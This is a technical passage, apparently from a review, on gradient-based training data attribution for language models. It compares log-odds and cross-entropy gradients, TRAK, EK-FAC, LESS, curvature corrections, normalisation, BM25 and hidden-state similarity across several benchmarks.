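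The log-odds gradients still vary in length, but they no longer shrink towards zero just because the model is confident. Measured at the model's output, before the gradient passes back through the network, their length is always between 1 and about 1.41. Under cross-entropy, it is between 0.7 and 0.99 for the token with probability 0.3, and between 0.01 and 0.014 for the one with probability 0.99.

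By the end of fine-tuning, the model usually predicts confidently the facts it has learned. The words that taught it those facts then contribute very little to the gradient, while incidental words it still predicts badly contribute a lot. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) describes a related problem under the name "saturation", in which gradients from fine-tuning contain almost no trace of a fact the model already knew beforehand.

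The small gradient still correctly describes further training, because another step on a token with probability 0.99 would hardly change the model. But it is a poor measure of what earlier steps on that token did. Log-odds gradients restore the token's weight, but like cosine similarity, they no longer estimate the change in loss from a training step.

TRAK comes close to this solution by taking the gradients of the log-odds, which it projects randomly and corrects for curvature. But Park and colleagues' algorithm also computes a factor of $1-p$ for each training example, which returns the score to cross-entropy. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) describes extending TRAK to language models by averaging its output function over all tokens. Yu and colleagues drop the $1-p$ factor.

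Liu and Yang (2024), in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, use a different correction that removes the same factor. They noticed that influence functions kept returning documents containing tokens with very large gradients, even when removing those documents and retraining barely changed the model. They therefore divided each token's gradient by its length before adding the gradients up, then normalised the total. The two losses give gradients in the same direction, so dividing each gradient by its length makes the gradients identical and cancels the $1-p$.

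Liu and Yang tested this on models that had memorised personal details of invented people. The normalised score improved tracing accuracy by 21% to 74% over the best earlier influence function when the answer repeated the training text. The improvement was 3% to 46% when the model had to infer the answer, such as a date of birth from the name of a festival.

### A benchmark of invented facts

Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark to find out which properties of a dataset make attribution fail. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, on newly invented facts. They then checked whether attribution methods could find the documents that stated each fact.

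In the first task, each fact defines a constant function, such as f7, which returns v7 for every input. The function names and values are new tokens added to the model's vocabulary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents in seven styles, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. The queries have the form "The output of f7(67)", and neither this wording nor their inputs appear in the documents.

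The second task teaches rules for sorting objects into two queues. For example, suitcases with a red strap might go to the Birch queue and all others to the Cedar queue, whatever their other properties. The queries use a different noun, such as "valise", and a combination of properties that does not appear in the documents.

Most experiments use 50 facts. The number of documents per fact, $N$, varies from 1 to 50, and the measure is the share of a fact's $N$ documents that rank in the top $N$. Random ranking would score 0.02 at every $N$. For the function task without distractors, the scores were:

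| Method | 1 document | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, 4,000 dimensions | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, 126,976 dimensions | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Grad-Dot is the plain dot product of gradients from the finished model. TRAK's score falls from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's falls from 0.70 to 0.45. Much of TRAK's drop comes from compression, since TRAK with the larger projection still scores 0.51 with 50 documents per fact.

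Some decline would be reasonable even for a perfect estimate of leave-one-out influence, because removing one of 50 documents that teach the same fact has little effect. With more documents per fact, the model also saw each one fewer times. Yu and colleagues trained each model for about 1,000 steps, so it saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact, but only four times when there were 50.

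The experiment also varied lexical distractors separately. For every document about f7, the version with distractors adds one line in the exact format of the query, such as "The output of g7(12) is v7". This line describes a different function, so it does not count as a correct result. With these lines in the training set, the scores for both versions of TRAK fell to roughly zero, while EK-FAC averaged 0.06 and BM25 averaged 0.96.

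The confidence factor explains TRAK's failure here. The model had memorised the fact documents, and their average $1-p$ was below 0.01. It predicted the distractors less well, and their average was 0.17 to 0.20. TRAK therefore gave the distractors roughly 20 to 30 times as much weight as the fact documents.

But the distractors may still influence the model. Each one ends in the same answer token as the query it imitates, so training on it could well make that answer more probable in that format. A method that ranks a distractor highly fails to find the document that defines the function, but it may have correctly identified a document that influenced the answer. Yu and colleagues did not retrain models on this benchmark to check.

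### Separating the loss from the choice of tokens

Yu and colleagues tried two changes, alone and together. The first was to take the documents' gradients from the log-odds loss, and the second was to score each document by the average of its ten highest token scores. The table gives Grad-Dot's recall for one model per task, each trained with 50 documents per fact.

| Task | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top 10 | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top 10 |
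|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 0.11 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions with distractors | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Sorting rules | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

With distractors, either change alone raises recall from 0.01 to about a third, and making both raises it to 1. Yu and colleagues present this as evidence that irrelevant tokens dilute the relevant ones. But without distractors, the log-odds loss is enough on its own, although the documents still contain more than 200 tokens each. It also accounts for most of the improvement on the sorting rules.

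Document length explains most of the gain from token selection in the middle row. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a fact document about 240. Suppose a distractor has one relevant token with a score of 1, a fact document has eight with a score of 2 each, and all other tokens score zero. The distractor's average is 1/12, or 0.083, and the fact document's is 16/240, or 0.067. Averaging therefore ranks the distractor first, although its total score is 1 and the fact document's is 16.

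Yu and colleagues' results support this explanation. Across all values of $N$ with distractors, log-odds Grad-Dot has a mean recall of 0.05 when it averages the scores of all tokens, 0.85 when it sums them, and 0.99 when it uses only the top ten. For EK-FAC, the figures are 0.18, 0.99 and 1.00. Summing recovers most of the lost recall here without discarding any tokens, though it would favour long documents in a more varied collection.

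Selecting tokens helps in some cases where length cannot explain the improvement. Under cross-entropy, it raised EK-FAC's average recall on the function task without distractors from 0.59 to 0.89. With token selection, the other methods reached at most 0.22 in the same setting, which suggests that they scored the relevant tokens too low for those tokens to be selected.

The choice of loss changes which tokens score highest. On the function task without distractors, the answer token was 5 to 11 times as common among a document's ten highest-scoring positions as in the whole document when the loss was log-odds, and 0.2 to 1.3 times as common when it was cross-entropy. For one query about a sorting rule, cross-entropy gave the highest scores to names of items and ranked a correct document 1,499th out of 1,500. With log-odds, the words for the outcome scored highest and the same document ranked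 12th.

Across six methods and all three versions of the benchmark, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. TrackStar, which rescales each document's projected gradient to the same length, gained the least. With distractors, its average recall was still only 0.13. Yu and colleagues suspect that the rescaling favours short documents, but they did not verify this.

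All these gradients came from the 129.9 million LoRA parameters, so using a small set of parameters does not prevent the problem. A token's gradient is its log-odds gradient multiplied by $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's predicted probability, and this factor is the same in every component. Choosing better components can remove other noise, but a token predicted with probability 0.99 still contributes only a hundredth of its log-odds gradient.

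### Retraining without the highest-ranked documents

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the log-odds ranking finds documents that affect a model. They used FTRACE-TREX, Akyürek and colleagues' dataset of 1.56 million training examples. Each example is a sentence from a Wikipedia abstract with part of it hidden, which the model has to fill in. Labels list the facts each sentence states.

They fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, for about five passes over this data. Then they selected 50 facts the model had learned, removed the 11,522 examples that a method ranked highest for those facts, and retrained from the original checkpoint. They repeated this with eight random seeds for each gradient method. The table gives the drop in accuracy on the 50 facts, in percentage points, compared with retraining on all the data.

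| Method | Published score | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | not available |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 |
| Grad-Dot | 7 | 22 | 23 |

Changing the loss made a large difference to every method, but selecting tokens made almost none. This fits the length explanation, because the published EK-FAC and Grad-Dot scores in this test already sum the token contributions instead of averaging them, and they leave out the loss on formatting tokens. Token selection has less to correct here than in a full document with hundreds of predictions.

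Removing all the examples labelled as stating the 50 facts, of which there were also 11,522, lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Removing BM25's selection, which contained 76% of these examples, lowered it by 15 points, while removing the best EK-FAC selection, which contained 28%, lowered it by 46. On this dataset, how well a method finds the labelled examples is a poor guide to how well it finds the influential ones.

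The larger drops came only partly from removing evidence for the particular facts. Removing the examples chosen with log-odds also lowered accuracy by 8 to 15 points on other facts of the same kind, such as other people's birthplaces. Yu and colleagues conclude that some of the removed examples teach the general pattern of the answers. The rankings are still fairly specific, because accuracy fell about three times as much on the 50 chosen facts as on the others.

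### Longer answers and less memorised data

Every answer in the Controlled Attribution Benchmark is a single token. For such a query, changing the query's loss to log-odds multiplies its gradient by a constant, which leaves Grad-Dot's ranking unchanged. In a longer answer, the change would give confident tokens more weight relative to the others, but the benchmark does not test whether that helps.

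It might for text the model wrote itself, because log-odds gradients, unlike cross-entropy gradients, do not generally average to zero over sampled answers. In the earlier yes-or-no example, dividing each gradient (−0.2 and +0.8) by its own $1-p$ gives −1 and +1, and the average over sampled answers is −0.6. The gradient now tends to point towards the answer the model prefers. It is an open question whether this would help find the original training example, but the Vienna test would be a simple way to check.

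The benchmark's models had also memorised their documents to an unusual degree. Fine-tuning reduced accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 49.5% to between 19.7% and 33.9% in the three models tested. Models that have memorised this much make confident predictions especially often, so the benchmark probably exaggerates how much log-odds would help with documents that a model saw once during its original training. The retraining results are more encouraging, since log-odds also helped after only about five passes.

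Anyone who selects tokens has to decide how many to keep. The best number was larger for the sorting rules than for the functions, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a real search has no correct answers to tune it against. Computing token scores also added about 45% to the running time of the EK-FAC experiments with 2,500 documents. Changing only the loss avoids both the tuning and the extra compute.

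Even with both changes, EK-FAC reached an average recall of only 0.55 on the sorting rules, and no other gradient method exceeded 0.35. BM25 text search took a few seconds and scored 1.00 because each rule's documents share distinctive words with its queries. The benchmark can therefore help diagnose why a gradient method misses a document, but it gives no reason to prefer gradients to text search for finding one.

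## Answer format, gradient size and the corrections for them

Changing the loss or selecting tokens affects how much each word of a document counts, but two documents can still have similar gradients for reasons unrelated to their subject. For example, a multiple-choice question about chemistry and one about law both train the model to answer with a single letter.

Suppose every gradient has a part of length 3 that depends only on the answer format and a perpendicular part of length 1 that depends only on the topic. Two examples then have a cosine of 0.9 if they share a format but have unrelated topics, and 0.1 if they share a topic but have unrelated formats. Dividing each gradient by its length does not help, because all the gradients are equally long. Format distorts a ranking only when the candidates' formats differ. If every candidate shared the query's format, the format would add 0.9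 to every score and the ranking would depend only on topic.

### The same questions in seven formats

In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues tested how far real gradients behave like this. Existing datasets cannot settle the question because their content and answer format tend to go together, as in tests of factual knowledge, which are often multiple choice. The researchers therefore put each of five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and the output of computer code, into seven answer formats. In two formats the answer is a judgement (True/False or Yes/No), in four it is one of four options (labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4), and in one it is written in JSON, a structured data format. They used 64 examples from each of the resulting 35 datasets.

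They computed gradients of the loss on the answer, leaving out the embedding and output matrices, where shared answer tokens could make the gradients similar. For each pair of datasets, they averaged the cosine similarity of the gradients over all pairs of examples.

These averages are hard to compare directly, because gradients vary more from example to example in some datasets than in others. Kim and colleagues treat each gradient, scaled to length 1, as a direction shared by its whole dataset plus independent noise. If $c_A$ is the average cosine between different examples within dataset $A$, the noise shrinks the average cosine between datasets $A$ and $B$, written $\hat c(A,B)$, by a factor of $\sqrt{c_A c_B}$. Dividing by this factor gives the cosine between the two shared directions:

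$$\tilde c(A,B)=\frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}}.$$

For example, if the cosines within the datasets average 0.25 and 0.16 and the cosine between them averages 0.08, the corrected value is 0.08/0.2, or 0.4.

The corrected cosine, averaged over eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, was about 0.4 for different tasks in the same format and about 0 for the same task in formats of different classes, such as True/False and A–D. Dataset pairs that shared neither task nor format averaged −0.001. Different formats within a class also aligned with each other, so the effect does not depend on the exact answer tokens. This ordering held at checkpoints from early in pretraining to its end, and after fine-tuning.

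This is strong evidence about datasets but weaker evidence about single examples. The correction treats whatever is specific to one question as noise and removes it, but an instance-level explanation needs that information. At most 64 of the 4,096 example pairs behind each average could involve the same question in two formats, so a strong match between those pairs would barely affect the average. Most answers were also only a word or a letter, which leaves little content for the gradient to reflect. Format may matter less for long written answers.

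Answer format could still have contributed to the full gradient's poor results on AMD OLMo's own answers. For instance, the answer about brain cells had a different layout from the original, so a candidate with a more similar layout could have ranked higher. Hinterleitner and colleagues did not test this.

### The formats LESS selects

Kim and colleagues also looked for this preference in a working system, *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024). *LESS* selects fine-tuning data by the cosine similarity between each candidate's gradient and the gradients of examples from a target benchmark. Xia and colleagues published the top 5% of a pool of 270,679 examples for each of three targets. The pool contained no data from the target benchmarks.

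Kim and colleagues sorted the examples by answer format with a set of rules, which matched their own labels on 27 of 30 examples. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Target | Its answer format | Share of the pool | Increase in the selection | Share of the selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | One letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times | 3% |
| BBH (reasoning) | Written-out reasoning | 3.2% | 2.4 times | 8% |
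| TyDiQA (questions in many languages) | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | 48% |

Each target's selection favoured its own format. Letter answers had the largest increase but still made up about 3% of the MMLU selection. Long answers were a fifth as common there as in the pool, so most of the selection must have been other brief answers. The increase for BBH depends on the rules used to classify formats, which recognised only 6% of one dataset of written-out reasoning. Counting that whole dataset as reasoning lowers the increase to 1.7 times. These selections also cannot separate the effect of format from that of content, because examples in the target's format may resemble the target in other ways. The controlled comparison of formats is better evidence of the effect of format.

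Gradient-based attribution can be right to favor training examples in the target's format. Kim and colleagues accept that such data often improves benchmark scores, and dispute only the interpretation that gradients identify the relevant skill. Similarly, if a model answers "B", training examples with single-letter answers may well have made that answer more probable. They explain why the model replied with a letter, but usually not why it chose B.

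### Large gradients rank highly for many queries

Answer format affects a gradient's direction. When examples are ranked by dot product, one with a very large gradient can also rank highly for many unrelated queries. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) measured how often this happens with influence functions. For each of 10,000 test images, it identified the five training images that most helped a small classifier. Only 4,869 different images filled those 50,000 places. The classifier gave their labels an average probability of 0.51, which suggests that many were unusual or mislabelled.

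Their solution, relative influence, limits how far reweighting an example may move the parameters. Changing the weight of example $z$ by $\epsilon$ shifts the parameters by about $-\epsilon H^{-1}g_z$, where $g_z$ is its gradient. An example that moves the parameters a long way can therefore change its weight only slightly. The example with the greatest effect on the query's loss within this limit is the one that maximises

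$$\frac{\lvert g_q^\top H^{-1}g_z\rvert}{\lVert H^{-1}g_z\rVert}.$$

Relative influence ranks training examples for a given query by the absolute cosine between the query's gradient and the parameter shift for each example. With this ranking, the 50,000 places went to 26,381 different images, with an average probability of 0.91. In a classifier that guessed the language of surnames, ordinary influence returned Russian names that the model had mistaken for Japanese, such as "Tokovoi", for the Russian name "Vasyukov", while relative influence returned "Gasyukov" and "Tsayukov".

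Relative influence requires an inverse-Hessian product for every training example. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* describes a version that needs less compute because it divides by the length of the plain gradient instead. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) found that such normalisation also helps with handwritten digits. The strongest proponents of a 5 became 5s in a similar style, whereas without normalisation they could include another digit mislabelled as a 5.

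In fine-tuning, gradient length also depends on the length of the answer. The loss averages over the answer's tokens, and their gradients partly cancel. If the token gradients were independent and equally long, a 4-token answer would have a gradient ten times as long as a 400-token answer. Xia and colleagues found that longer answers had much shorter gradients. With dot products instead of cosine similarity, LESS selected much shorter examples, and the resulting models did markedly worse, sometimes worse than with random selection.

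If the loss is summed instead, a few tokens with large gradients can dominate a whole text. Choe and colleagues observed this with LoGra and reduced it by dividing by each example's influence on itself.

### What normalisation discards

Gradient size is partly useful information and partly a source of error. Liu and Yang compared influence estimates for a logistic regression model with actual retraining and found that the errors grew in proportion to gradient size. Ranking examples by raw score will therefore tend to place some at the top because their errors are large.

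But an example with a large gradient may also have had a large effect. Barshan and colleagues checked this by removing the top-ranked training image for each of 100 test images and retraining a digit classifier:

| How the removed image was chosen | Increase in the test image's loss | Distance the parameters moved |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.0106 | 0.039 |
| Relative influence | 0.0084 | 0.004 |
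| Most similar image | 0.0048 | 0.003 |

Relative influence kept about 80% of the effect on the test image while changing the model a tenth as much. The difference in effect is about the size of the standard errors, so the true loss from normalising may be smaller or larger than 20%. Someone looking for bad data would want the ranking that shows outliers, while someone explaining one prediction would usually want the ranking that shows examples specific to it.

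Cosine similarity also ignores gradient size, so an example that the model already predicts almost perfectly can rank first if its tiny gradient happens to point in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the output being explained.

Cosine similarity also doesn't treat long and short texts equally. Suppose a text has one relevant token, whose gradient points in the query's direction, and every other token's gradient points in its own unrelated direction. If all these gradients have length 1, the cosine is 0.5 for a four-token fragment and 0.2 for a 25-token sentence. *TRIM* (2025) reports that LESS's selections for a mathematics benchmark averaged 323 tokens, while those of TRIM's own method, which scores tokens separately, averaged 446. This could mean that LESS is still biased toward short texts despite using cosine similarity, that TRIM is biased toward long ones, or both.

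### Dividing by curvature

Normalisation changes a gradient's length but leaves a direction shared across gradients as prominent as before. Influence functions can reduce the gradient's component in that direction because they divide each part of the gradient by the curvature of the training loss.

Suppose a model has two directions, one for answer format and one for topic. The query's gradient is (3, 1). The curvature is 10 along the format direction and 1 along the topic direction.

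| Candidate | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine | Dot product after dividing by curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: same format, unrelated topic | (4, 0) | 12 | 0.95 | 1.2 |
| B: weaker match in format, same topic | (2, 2) | 8 | 0.89 | 2.6 |

A ranks first by dot product and by cosine. Dividing by curvature reduces A's score from 12 to 12/10 = 1.2. B's score becomes 6/10 + 2 = 2.6, so B now ranks first.

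For language models, researchers usually replace the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which averages the products of gradient entries over answers sampled from the model. The curvature along a direction is then the average squared gradient in that direction. Nearly every example has a large gradient along the format direction, so its curvature is high, and dividing by the curvature reduces the direction's effect on the score.

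Dividing by curvature reduces whatever is common, whether or not it is format. A rare format would have low curvature, so the correction could make a match in that format count for more. JSON answers, for instance, made up only 0.1% of LESS's pool. Kim and colleagues measured only uncorrected gradients, so it is unclear how much the correction would weaken the effect they found.

### How EK-FAC approximates the curvature

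The Fisher matrix is as large as the Hessian, so it also has to be approximated. EK-FAC builds on an older approximation called K-FAC, which makes the matrix manageable in two steps.

K-FAC first ignores interactions between different weight matrices, which leaves one block of curvature for each matrix. The block for one attention matrix in AMD OLMo would still take up about 70 terabytes.

The second step treats the two short vectors behind each token's gradient, the input $a$ and the error signal $\delta$, as statistically independent, so K-FAC can average them separately:

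$$\mathbb{E}\big[(aa^\top)\otimes(\delta\delta^\top)\big]\approx \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]\otimes\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]=A\otimes S.$$

For the same attention matrix, $A$ and $S$ together take up about 34 megabytes.

An eigenvector of $A$ or $S$ is a vector that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. Combining one eigenvector from each matrix gives a direction in the space of gradients, and K-FAC estimates the curvature along it as the product of the two eigenvalues. This estimate is wrong if the input and the error signal are related. Suppose that $a^2$ is 4 and $\delta^2$ is 1 for half of the tokens, and the other way round for the rest. The average of $a^2\delta^2$ is 4, but K-FAC multiplies the two averages and gets 2.5 × 2.5, or 6.25.

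EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but remeasures the curvature along each one by averaging the squared gradients in that direction, which would give 4 in this example. Grosse and colleagues explain that this is practical because it requires only one number per parameter. To correct the query's gradient, EK-FAC expresses it in these directions, divides each entry by its curvature plus a damping constant, and converts the result back. The calculation needs only matrices the size of the layer's input and output, and the eigenvectors can be reused for every later query.

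Some errors remain. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) points out that EK-FAC corrects the amount of curvature along each direction but not the directions themselves, so it misses any interaction between them. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that EK-FAC also ignores interactions between layers, and that researchers usually sample only one answer per input, which adds noise.

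Correcting for curvature can greatly change how training documents rank. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, fine-tuned seven base models on five datasets each and scored 1,000 training documents per model. The rank correlation between plain gradient scores and Hessian-corrected ones was negligible. They could still use the plain scores to predict which of two documents would have the higher corrected score. With gradients rescaled as the Adam optimizer does, the predictions were correct for 56% of pairs on general instruction data and roughly 67% to 76% on the other datasets.

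Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the correction changes the scores but preserves information about which document is more relevant. However, they fitted a separate predictor for each query, and its weight could be negative, so a completely reversed ranking would count as perfectly predictable. High predictability with an average correlation near zero suggests that the correction preserved much of the order for some queries and reversed it for others.

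### Which properties the scores follow

These corrections are useful only if they move the relevant training examples to the top of the ranking. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence*. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each property, such as a grammatical rule, they also trained a model on the same data without the sentences that showed the property. They then kept only the queries that the model trained on all the data got right and the other model got wrong, and checked whether attribution methods retrieved the removed sentences.

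Each grammatical query is a pair of sentences that differ only in whether they follow the rule. Sindlinger and colleagues scored each training sentence by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. The subtraction removes much of what the two sentences share. In the two-direction example, suppose the gradient is (3, 1) for the right answer and (3, −1) for a wrong answer in the same format. Their difference is (0, 2), so A scores 0 and B scores 4 even without a curvature correction.

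The table shows results for the largest model. Accuracy is for all sentence pairs, with and without the relevant training sentences. The last three columns give the average share of the top ten results, out of about five million candidates, that had the property. All three methods compress the gradients and use cosine similarity. TrackStar and K-FAC also correct for curvature.

| Correct and incorrect sentence | Accuracy with / without | Plain gradients | TrackStar | K-FAC |
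|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% / 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% / 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% / 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% / 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC beat plain gradients by 9 to 18 percentage points on every rule, which is good evidence that correcting for curvature helps. EK-FAC's extra step made almost no difference here. On a smaller sample, Sindlinger and colleagues found a rank correlation of at least 0.97 between EK-FAC's scores and K-FAC's.

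Many of the misses were still related to the rule. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" also matches a pronoun to a boy. The hits often closely matched the query's wording. For words like "anymore", which normally need a negative, about 30% of the hits used a different word of the same kind. For reflexives and question order, under 3% used a different form from the query's. BM25 scored 100% on reflexives, probably because subtracting the incorrect sentence leaves it searching for "himself". It matched K-FAC on question order but did worse on the other two rules.

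The scores depend on what the model learned, not only on the text. Precision was generally higher for queries the model had learned from the removed sentences than for other queries, but the gap was small for reflexives and question order.

Someone explaining a real output may not have an incorrect version to subtract. Using the correct sentence alone gave similar results for "there" sentences and question order, but was not enough for reflexives or words like "anymore".

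Facts were harder. Sindlinger and colleagues trained another model on Wikipedia after removing sentences that mentioned both names in a fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the names, unless it was very common. Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, which left 261 facts that only the full model got right. At most 26% of the top ten results mentioned both names.

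In a separate breakdown of K-FAC's results, 66% of the retrieved sentences mentioned only one of the names. Some of these may have helped the model learn the fact, so counting them all as misses is probably too strict. It is harder to defend the roughly 22% of results that were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to normalisation, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

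Their models are small and they trained each one only once, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models. The experiment shows that the removed sentences mattered as a group, but it doesn't show that each retrieved sentence did.

### Choosing a layer that is stable across wordings

A different approach is to look for a part of the model whose gradients change little when only the wording changes. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) wrote five versions of the prompts for each target benchmark. One version of a mathematics prompt begins "Solve the following math problem", and another begins "Here is a math problem, give the answer".

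For each layer, they measured the average size of the gradient-based update, $\mu$, and how much the update varied across the five versions, $\sigma$. They standardised both across layers and chose the layer with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu-0.7\,\hat\sigma.$$

They ranked the training data by cosine similarity in that layer alone, then combined this ranking with one based on how similar the texts were in meaning.

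To measure stability, they selected the top 5% of the training data separately for each version of the prompts and compared the selections. Overlap is the number of examples that two selections share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two selections of 100 examples with 70 in common have an overlap of 54%. The last two columns show the average improvement, in percentage points, on five benchmarks over fine-tuning on a random 5%.

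| Method | Overlap, Llama 2 7B | Overlap, Qwen3 4B | Improvement, Llama 2 7B | Improvement, Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, all layers | 49.1% | 35.7% | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| LESS, all layers | 48.2% | 40.0% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Chosen layer only | 56.4% | 47.0% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Chosen layer and text similarity | 58.3% | 48.7% | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Most of the gain in stability comes from choosing the layer. However, LESS was more stable than the full method on TyDiQA with Qwen3 (62.8% compared with 50.0%). Gu and colleagues also used the same five versions to choose the layer and measure the overlap, which favours their method, although choosing among about 30 layers limits overfitting.

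The method took 21.4 processor hours, compared with 74.1 for LESS, because it used one checkpoint and LESS used four. Computing the gradients took 20 hours for the single checkpoint and an average of 17.5 hours for each of LESS's, so restricting the comparison to one layer saved no time.

The chosen layers were always near the middle of the model, where Hinterleitner and colleagues had found that retrieving a single original worked worst. Selecting data for a whole benchmark, like finding wrong labels, does not require a layer to distinguish between similar texts.

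Stable rankings can also be wrong. The five versions change the instructions and labels around a question but keep the answer the same, so a layer whose gradients reflected only the answer format would look perfectly stable. The improvement on the benchmarks suggests that the chosen layers capture more than format. But matching formats can itself raise benchmark scores, so the improvement does not rule out the preference that Kim and colleagues found.

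## Text matching, hidden states and other alternatives

The corrections described so far all start from the gradients of a model's weights. Several other methods avoid those gradients or replace part of them. Most take far less compute, and on many benchmarks they find the expected examples more often. However, their scores mean something different, and several of these methods do not estimate the effect of training.

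### Scoring by shared words

BM25 adds up a score for each query word $w$ that a document contains. One common form is

$$\sum_{w}\log\frac{N}{n_w}\cdot\frac{f_w\,(k+1)}{f_w+k\,(1-b+b\,\ell/\bar\ell)},$$

where $n_w$ of the $N$ documents contain the word, this document contains it $f_w$ times, $\ell$ is the document's length and $\bar\ell$ the average length. A word found in 10 of 1,000 documents has a weight of 4.6, and one found in half of them has a weight of 0.7. With the typical settings $k=1.5$ and $b=0.75$, the second factor is 1 for a single occurrence in a document of average length, 1.43 for two occurrences, and never more than 2.5. For a single occurrence in a document twice as long, it is 0.69.

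This works well for names, unusual terms and copied passages. But BM25 doesn't use the model, so it ranks the documents the same way whether or not the model trained on them. It is also less accurate when text is reworded. *FASTTRACK* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2024) searched 10,000 sentences for the sources of 100 facts. BM25's top result was correct for 83% of the queries, but for only 62% after a program paraphrased them.

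BM25 also doesn't measure whether a text supports a claim. For the claim that Alloy Digital's network reached more than 100 million visitors a month, it ranked a sentence giving 221 million first and one giving 95 million second. The third was about a franchise that had sold "more than 26 million units".

### Comparing hidden states

A hidden state is the vector that a model computes for a token at a given layer. Representation similarity usually compares two texts by the cosine similarity of their final-layer hidden states at the last token. Some versions average over all the tokens or use an earlier layer. For AMD OLMo, the method needs 2,048 numbers per example, compared with 1.18 billion for the full gradient, and it requires only a forward pass.

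Attention lets the last position draw on the whole text, so its hidden state can reflect the topic or the kind of request. Two texts can therefore have similar hidden states even when they share few words. But comparing hidden states only measures how similarly the model processes the texts. It doesn't estimate how training on one of them affected the model, and two similar texts would probably have similar hidden states even if the model had not been trained on either.

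Chen and colleagues give an example in which hidden states and gradients go wrong in different ways. The query was "Comptroller of Maryland is a legal term in ___", and the answer was "Maryland". The closest match by hidden states was "the Mayor of ___", which is also about a public office but has the answer "Moscow". TracIn's top result was correct, but its second was a list of American states with "Maryland" as the missing word. The gradient comes only from predicting the answer, so two examples with the same answer can match even if they have nothing else in common.

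### Tracing real facts

Akyürek and colleagues ran the first large comparison of these approaches in 2022, using their FTRACE-TREX dataset of Wikipedia sentences. The queries were about facts the model had learned only during fine-tuning. For each query, the methods ranked all the correct sentences, BM25's top 100 results, 100 examples with the same answer and 100 random examples.

BM25's mean reciprocal rank was 0.78, compared with 0.64 for hidden states and 0.49 for TracIn, which rose to 0.62 with checkpoints from pretraining. The researchers tuned the layers and other settings of both neural methods but did not tune BM25. The small candidate set also helped the neural methods. It included all the incorrect examples that BM25 scored highest, so BM25 would score the same in a full search, but the other methods might have ranked some of the 1.5 million excluded examples above the correct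 ones.

The larger search by Chen and colleagues suggests that this matters. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.40 for BM25, 0.02 for TracIn and 0.01 for hidden states.

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) adapted the same data for models that generate text from left to right. It used 285 facts and a training set of 6,708 examples, 10 of which supported each fact. The first two columns below give recall at 50 on this test. A random ranking would score less than 0.01.

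| Method | Real facts, Pythia 1B | Real facts, Llama 3.2 1B | Swapped facts, Pythia 1B | Swapped facts, Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.780 | 0.858 | 0.305 | 0.236 |
| Hidden states | 0.120 | 0.450 | 0.376 | 0.552 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.226 | 0.129 | 0.493 | 0.584 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.113 | 0.049 | 0.466 | 0.465 |
| EK-FAC | 0.132 | 0.087 | 0.465 | 0.485 |

The way these benchmarks define a correct result almost guarantees BM25's very large lead on real facts. A sentence counts as correct if it states the same fact as the query, so it nearly always contains the same two names, and BM25 gives the most weight to rare words such as names. The labels also depend only on the text, and nobody checked whether each labelled sentence had changed the model's answer.

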